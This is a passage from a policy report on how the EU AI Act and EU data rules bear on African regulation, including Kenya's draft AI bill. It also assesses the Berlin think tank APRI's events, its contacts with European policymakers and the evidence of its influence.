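In other respects the figure is too high for the credit-scoring company. It includes up to €114,150 for outside audits and reviews, which the adopted Act does not require for credit scoring. Without them, the first-year total falls to between €187,000 and €287,000. The study also assumed European wages. Its estimate for a company with 50 employees was lower, at €216,000 to €319,000 including the audits. However, the figure excludes the cost of meeting the technical requirements, which the study counted separately at about €29,000 a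 year for each system.

So "up to €400,000" is neither a maximum nor a typical cost. A new company entering the European market with a high-risk product would probably still spend a six-figure sum, enough to keep many African start-ups out. The Act gives small companies priority in regulatory sandboxes, where they can test products under a regulator's supervision, but only if they have an office or branch in the EU.

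### Is there a Brussels effect in Africa?

Strong evidence shows that African governments have followed the EU on data protection. Ferracane, González Ugarte and van der Marel (2025) compared African countries' data rules in *The Brussels effect in Africa*. Only seven had a comprehensive data protection law in 2010, but 36 of the 54 had one by 2023, and most of these laws resemble the GDPR.

However, governments did not simply copy the EU's rules. In a draft of the article, Ferracane and colleagues counted 26 countries that allow personal data to leave under certain conditions, as the EU does, and another 14 with stricter controls of the kind associated with China. Nine of those 14, including Algeria, Côte d'Ivoire and Zambia, require both government approval and the individual's consent.

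The European model's benefit to African trade is less certain. Ferracane and colleagues studied the effect of data rules using a gravity model, which estimates trade between two countries from factors such as their size and distance. They found that pairs of African countries that both had comprehensive data protection laws traded fewer digital services with each other. The published article, *The Brussels effect in Africa* (2025), estimates that open data flows could raise this trade by 10.3%, or about $125 million.

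This only weakly supports Adams's worry about compliance costs. Many of the African trade figures are estimates, some from gravity models, so Ferracane and colleagues urge caution. An earlier study of 143 economies found that combining strong data protection at home with open transfers was best for digital trade. $125 million is also a small sum for a continent, and a government might reasonably accept the loss in return for better privacy.

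For AI, the Brussels effect has so far appeared mainly in draft laws. Kenya and Ethiopia have tabled bills that follow the EU's risk-based approach, and Morocco, Egypt and Nigeria are considering legislation, according to two technology law scholars writing in Stuff, a South African technology magazine. Kenya's bill borrows the Act's structure for high-risk systems, although Crum had predicted that other governments might copy the Act's bans but would find its procedural rules for those systems hard to copy.

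Kenya's bill is meant to follow the EU's law, but it borrows the structure badly in one respect. The EU lists particular uses as high-risk. In education, for example, it regulates systems that assess students or decide who gets a place, and leaves most other school software alone. The Kenyan bill designates whole sectors, including healthcare, finance and employment, according to the law firm Bowmans. A large bank that uses AI to approve loans and a small company that uses it for bookkeeping could therefore face similar duties, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026*, by the law firm Oraro. Companies would also have to keep records of a high-risk system's inputs and outputs for at least five years, whereas the EU's minimum for automatic logs is six months. Kenyan companies could end up with heavier duties than their European competitors.

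Almada and Radu expected other governments to copy the AI Act, including its weaknesses, because product safety law protects fundamental rights poorly. Companies would interpret vague legal requirements with help from private standards bodies that seldom consult the public. The Kenyan draft would guard against this to some extent by requiring both providers and users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on human rights before use. The EU requires this only of some users, such as public bodies and banks.

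Kenya's selective copying looks more like the experimentation Crum described than a straightforward Brussels effect. But parliaments may still change or reject these bills.

### Should African governments borrow EU rules?

Crum's doubts about the Brussels effect provide the best argument for borrowing. Microsoft gave its customers GDPR rights worldwide, but AI products are easier to split by market, so a company can sell a carefully tested version in Europe and a cheaper one in Africa. If it does, only local law will protect African users.

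Borrowing also saves work. A regulator with few staff could draw on European guidance and court rulings, and exporters could prepare one set of documents for both markets. *How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules*, from ECDPM, a European think tank on relations with Africa, recommends the Act as a model for both regions in assessing risks to fundamental rights. Mwanaspoti's *What the new EU AI Act means for Kenya* suggests that Kenya adopt the EU's regulatory sandboxes, a tool Kenya's financial regulator already uses. Writing a policy from scratch doesn't guarantee quality either. South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026 after readers found AI-generated references in it, iAfrica reported.

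The case against borrowing is mostly about enforcement. The scholars in Stuff argue that many African countries have data protection laws that their regulators cannot afford to enforce, and that AI laws would probably go unenforced too. The Lawyers Hub report counted 39 countries with working data protection authorities, up from fewer than ten in 2015, so more countries now have regulators, but the regulators lack money. The scholars suggest considering a moratorium on high-risk AI in fields such as healthcare until better rules are ready. A moratorium could also do harm, since Ethiopia and Rwanda have used AI to screen for tuberculosis and cervical cancer.

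A government with a small regulator would do better to copy the Act's bans and its rules for public bodies first, and leave the duties for private high-risk systems until later. The bans and public-sector rules are fairly specific, cover the surveillance and benefit systems that worried Adams most, and cost small companies almost nothing.

Adams also wanted the EU and Africa to explore a coordinated response to AI, based on a shared commitment to fundamental rights. The brief does not specify who would coordinate it or what they would agree on. The Lawyers Hub report makes more specific proposals: a regular dialogue between African and European data protection authorities, African participation in the EU's adequacy process, a joint research consortium under African leadership, and an agreement on AI in elections. It also proposes a $200 million fund to build up African regulators over five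 years, or about $740,000 a year for each country.

The dialogue would be the cheapest of these and could be the most useful. A company that sells a high-risk system in Europe will have to document its data, testing and known limits in detail. If European authorities agreed to share the relevant parts, a regulator in Nairobi could check a system sold in Kenya without first making every local company produce the same paperwork.

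## Events and contacts with policymakers in Berlin and Brussels

In late 2021, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, APRI ran two webinars on digital policy, but neither panel included an EU official. Later events brought APRI into closer contact with European policymakers, especially in Berlin, but were mostly about minerals, trade and development cooperation.

### The two digital webinars

APRI held the first webinar, about the digital agenda brief, jointly with the University of Johannesburg on 20 October 2021. According to APRI's report on the event, *State of Africa's Digital Agenda* (2021), the 48 participants came from think tanks, companies, funders, regional economic bodies and universities. The list does not include governments or EU institutions, though some of the funders may have been European.

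Abimbola, who wrote the brief with Bhaso Ndzendze and Aggad, opened the event. Ndzendze presented the findings and Aggad moderated the panel. The panellists were more independent. Alison Gillwald directed Research ICT Africa, Aliyu Aboki headed the West Africa Telecommunications Regulators Assembly, and Treasure Maphanga had been the AU Commission's director of trade and industry.

The panellists' comments made the brief's plan for a common African framework look harder to carry out. Aboki pointed to weak state capacity, competing priorities and low literacy in many countries. Gillwald warned against adding AI and broadband to infrastructure that already has gaps. Maphanga saw large benefits in the AfCFTA's single market but said it would not solve every problem.

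APRI also raised Europe's role indirectly, with a question on the programme about what foreign partners "can and should" do in Africa's digital space. Ibraheem Sanusi, an adviser at GIZ's African Union office, could have answered from experience. He was listed as a fourth panellist, but the later report names only the other three. The report's conclusions call for policies centred on people, better use of African data and coordination across the continent, but don't answer the question about foreign partners.

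As next steps, APRI and the university proposed more research and work with Africa's regional economic communities on harmonising digital policy. This suited the brief's recommendations, which were mainly for African governments, but would not bring its criticisms of EU treaties and aid to a European audience.

The AI webinar followed on 1 December 2021. Adams presented a policy brief, evidently an early version of the one APRI published six months later. Chenai Chair, an APRI fellow and adviser to the technology non-profit Mozilla, moderated. The other panellists were Adekemi Omotubora, a law lecturer at the University of Lagos, and Rebecca Ryakitimbo, a Mozilla fellow in Tanzania. One of the questions was how Africa could gain a larger place in global AI governance.

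The panel took place two years before the European Parliament and EU governments agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, so there was still time to press for changes on click work or socio-economic rights. An official who knew the proposal could have told the panel which of these changes were realistic, and would probably have caught the brief's mistake about the Act's risk categories before publication.

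### Europe–Africa events since 2022

APRI's broader events gave it better access to policymakers. The table gives the details that APRI announced beforehand or published afterwards.

| Date | Subject | Format | Partners | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 February 2022 | Investment between Africa and Europe | Online | Office of Pierrette Herzberger-Fofana, MEP | The MEP's office, as co-host |
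| 18 February 2025 | Africa, Europe and China | Berlin, invitation only | Global Neighbours | None among the named speakers |
| 3 December 2025 | Africa–Europe relations | Berlin and online | Friedrich Ebert Stiftung | EU, German and AU representatives, unnamed |
| 21 January 2026 | Critical raw materials | In person and online | Stiftung Mercator, South African embassy | The embassy, as co-host |
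| 25 March 2026 | How to approach the EU | Berlin and online | K4T network | None among the named speakers |
| 8 October 2026 | What will replace development aid | Online | None | A German official and a former Nigerian foreign minister |

APRI's most direct contact with the European Parliament was a webinar in February 2022, organised with the office of the German Green MEP Herzberger-Fofana the day before an AU–EU summit opened in Brussels (APRI, 2022). The webinar built on a volume edited by Abimbola and Aggad. Isabelle Ramdoo, of an intergovernmental forum on mining, moderated a discussion among panellists from the African Climate Foundation, a trade policy centre in Dakar and the Institute for Security Studies in Pretoria.

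Herzberger-Fofana was not among the listed speakers. An MEP's office can co-host an event without the MEP adopting its arguments, but the office is still a useful contact because MEPs can table amendments. At the time, Parliament was working on the AI Act, and APRI was three months from publishing its second digital brief. However, the webinar was about investment, and none of the panellists came from a digital policy organisation.

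The Berlin event in February 2025 was for invited analysts, academics and practitioners. According to APRI's *Africa, Europe, China* (2025), one question at the event was what Europe could learn from China's engagement in Africa. Digital networks would have been an obvious example, since Huawei has built many there.

The conference of 3 December 2025, which APRI organised with the Friedrich Ebert Stiftung, a political foundation close to Germany's Social Democrats, was more ambitious. The announcement, *Africa-Europe Relations in a Changing Global Political Order* (2025), listed a panel with EU, German and AU representatives, followed by two parallel workshops on critical raw materials, trade and industrialisation. APRI expected about 100 people, with at least 20 in each workshop and officials from the relevant ministries. Officials are more likely to discuss a policy's details in a workshop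 of that size than in a webinar. Neither workshop was to cover digital rules, although the Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus, which reopened the AI Act, two weeks earlier.

APRI suggested in the announcement that Germany could act as an intermediary between Europe and Africa. Berlin is a sensible place to try to influence EU law because Germany has a large vote in the Council, where national governments negotiate legislation. But the economics and justice ministries led Germany's work on the AI Act, while APRI's best-documented contacts are with the development ministry. Svenja Schulze attended an APRI event when she was development minister, and APRI listed Henrik Maihack, who heads the secretariat of the ministry's South-North Commission, for the anniversary panel in October 2026.

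The January 2026 event on raw materials is the best model for what APRI could do on digital law. According to APRI's *Bridging Vision and Action* (2026), the institute launched interactive infographics there on the EU's Critical Raw Materials Act and Africa's Green Minerals Strategy. The programme also covered South Africa's minerals strategy and the German industry federation's plans for Africa. At a similar event on digital law, APRI could compare the AI Act with the AU's AI strategy and Kenya's bill, and ask a Nairobi software company what each would cost.

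APRI seems to have had priorities other than digital policy. APRI (2026) listed 17 events between February 2025 and April 2026. About half were on minerals, energy or climate, and none had digital policy or AI in its title.

The think tank ECDPM was more active on digital policy in the same period. The European Business Council for Africa (2025) advertised an ECDPM event in Brussels on 16 October 2025 to launch studies of AI in African health, education and agriculture. Six months later, according to *ACFTA's digital trade agenda* (ECDPM, 2026), the think tank and the UN Development Programme were to hold a closed briefing on the AfCFTA's digital protocol for African diplomatic missions and EU permanent representations. EU governments negotiate laws in Brussels through these representations, so they would be a good audience for APRI's arguments about the AI Act.

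### K4T and the European Policy Centre

The meeting on 25 March 2026 was about how African think tanks can work with the EU. "K4T" almost certainly stands for Knowledge for Transformation, a project that GIZ has run for Germany's development ministry to bring African economic research to policymakers. GIZ's *Knowledge for Transformation (K4T)* (2025) lists the project as running from January 2022 to June 2025, so the meeting presumably belonged to a later phase.

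The project helps more than 20 think tanks work together, links them with development agencies and helps fund a World Bank programme for African economists. GIZ counted over 85 events at which its partners advised development agencies, and more than 15 exchanges between the ministry's leadership and the think tanks.

According to APRI's *Approaching the EU* (2026), the March meeting was meant to give these partners practical strategies for dealing with EU institutions. Two of the speakers came from the European Policy Centre (EPC), a think tank in Brussels. Almut Möller is its director for European and global affairs, and Johannes Greubel heads its transnationalisation programme. They could explain how EU institutions work but had no power to change laws. The other speakers were Abimbola, Amandine Gnanguênon, who heads APRI's geopolitics programme, and the security analyst Lidet Tadesse Shiferaw.

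APRI cited its "partnerships/collaborations" with the EPC as an example of successful cooperation, but did not name a specific one. The two had exchanges in 2024 but have no known joint publication or event on digital policy. They may have worked together privately, which is common among think tanks and can be effective, but outsiders cannot assess such work.

The advice would have been useful for digital policy then, because the EU was still negotiating the Digital Omnibus, which took effect four months after the meeting. African think tanks with views on the AI Act had a last chance to comment on the new dates and the other amendments.

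### The EU Senior Fellow

On 5 August 2026, APRI announced that François Sennesael had joined its geopolitics programme as EU Senior Fellow. Sennesael has a doctorate in politics from Oxford and has worked for the UN, the Belgian foreign ministry and the International Crisis Group. The job includes bringing African perspectives into European debates, which could give APRI the regular contact with Brussels that its digital work lacked.

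The initial plans are mostly about subjects other than digital policy. Sennesael (2026), in *Spotlight*, asked how Europe could support African climate and energy plans without creating dependency, and how raw materials deals could help African countries industrialise. Digitalisation comes up only as one of the areas where India is expanding in Africa.

Sennesael's September essay on tracking foreign rules during drafting is also about minerals and industrial policy. Its main example is Europe's failure to respond in time to the US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which included $369 billion for energy and climate measures. European policymakers were so pleased by America's return to climate policy that they overlooked the requirements to use American-made goods. By the time they noticed, the law had passed and they could only ask for exemptions.

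Sennesael wants African governments to avoid the same mistake by working out which pending laws affect African interests and where officials in each foreign capital settle their disagreements. Rwanda, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Morocco already pay Western lobbying firms, but Sennesael doubts that friendly articles and summit photographs give them much leverage.

This is good advice, but the example shows that it is hard to follow. The EU has far more officials than any African foreign ministry, and it still missed provisions worth billions. African interviewees in *The Global Gateway and the EU as a digital actor in Africa* (Teevan and Domingo, 2022) said their officials needed more digital expertise because they often faced larger European teams. A think tank that tracked EU laws for several governments would be cheaper than 55 separate monitoring units, and APRI could reasonably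 take on the job.

African governments had no vote on the AI Act, but if they had known about it early, they could have objected to the rule that companies need an office or branch in the EU to get priority access to regulatory sandboxes. A sympathetic MEP or EU government could have proposed an exception for African exporters. Asking for one in 2022 would have cost much less than opening a branch in Europe now.

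### Evidence of influence

Attendance is easy to document, but it is weak evidence of influence, partly because officials attend many events out of courtesy. The 48 people at the 2021 webinar may have learned something, but APRI's report does not mention anyone who planned to change a policy. The figure of about 100 attendees for the December 2025 conference was a forecast.

A citation is better evidence because it shows that somebody used the work. Teevan and Domingo, both at ECDPM, cited the 2021 brief for a point about Ghana's plans to expand its digital economy. Their paper drew on more than 20 interviews and conversations with European and African policymakers, and the French foreign ministry supported it. The brief therefore reached researchers close to EU policy, but they used it for facts about Ghana rather than for an argument about European rules.

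The same paper lists several think tanks that were shaping African digital debates, including Research ICT Africa and Pollicy. It does not list APRI, partly because the passage is about African organisations and APRI is in Berlin. The list also suggests that Adams, Gillwald and Iyer did not need APRI to become known to European researchers. APRI could offer them access to German officials, but the two digital webinars provided little.

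A citation in a Commission impact assessment or a parliamentary report would be stronger evidence of influence than an event or meeting, because those documents contribute directly to legislation. It is unclear whether any of them cites APRI.

It is hardest to show that APRI changed policy. GIZ reports that K4T partners contributed to the German development ministry's 2023 Africa strategy, but it doesn't say what each partner contributed or which passages changed. GIZ also ran K4T, so it had an interest in reporting success. Any influence APRI had on the strategy would be on German development policy rather than EU digital law.

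Similar wording is also weak evidence of APRI's influence. The AI Act's widened ban on exploiting vulnerable people fits Adams's concern about poverty, but European campaigners also wanted broader bans, and nothing connects the change to APRI.

The African Center for Economic Transformation, another K4T partner, has stronger evidence of influence in a different field. African finance ministers asked it in spring 2023 to develop a joint position on reforming the global financial system, and in October they and their development partners adopted the Marrakech Framework. This shows who wanted the think tank's advice and what they did next, though it doesn't prove that the think tank caused the agreement. APRI would have similar evidence on digital policy if an African government asked it for a position on an EU proposal and then took that position to Brussels.
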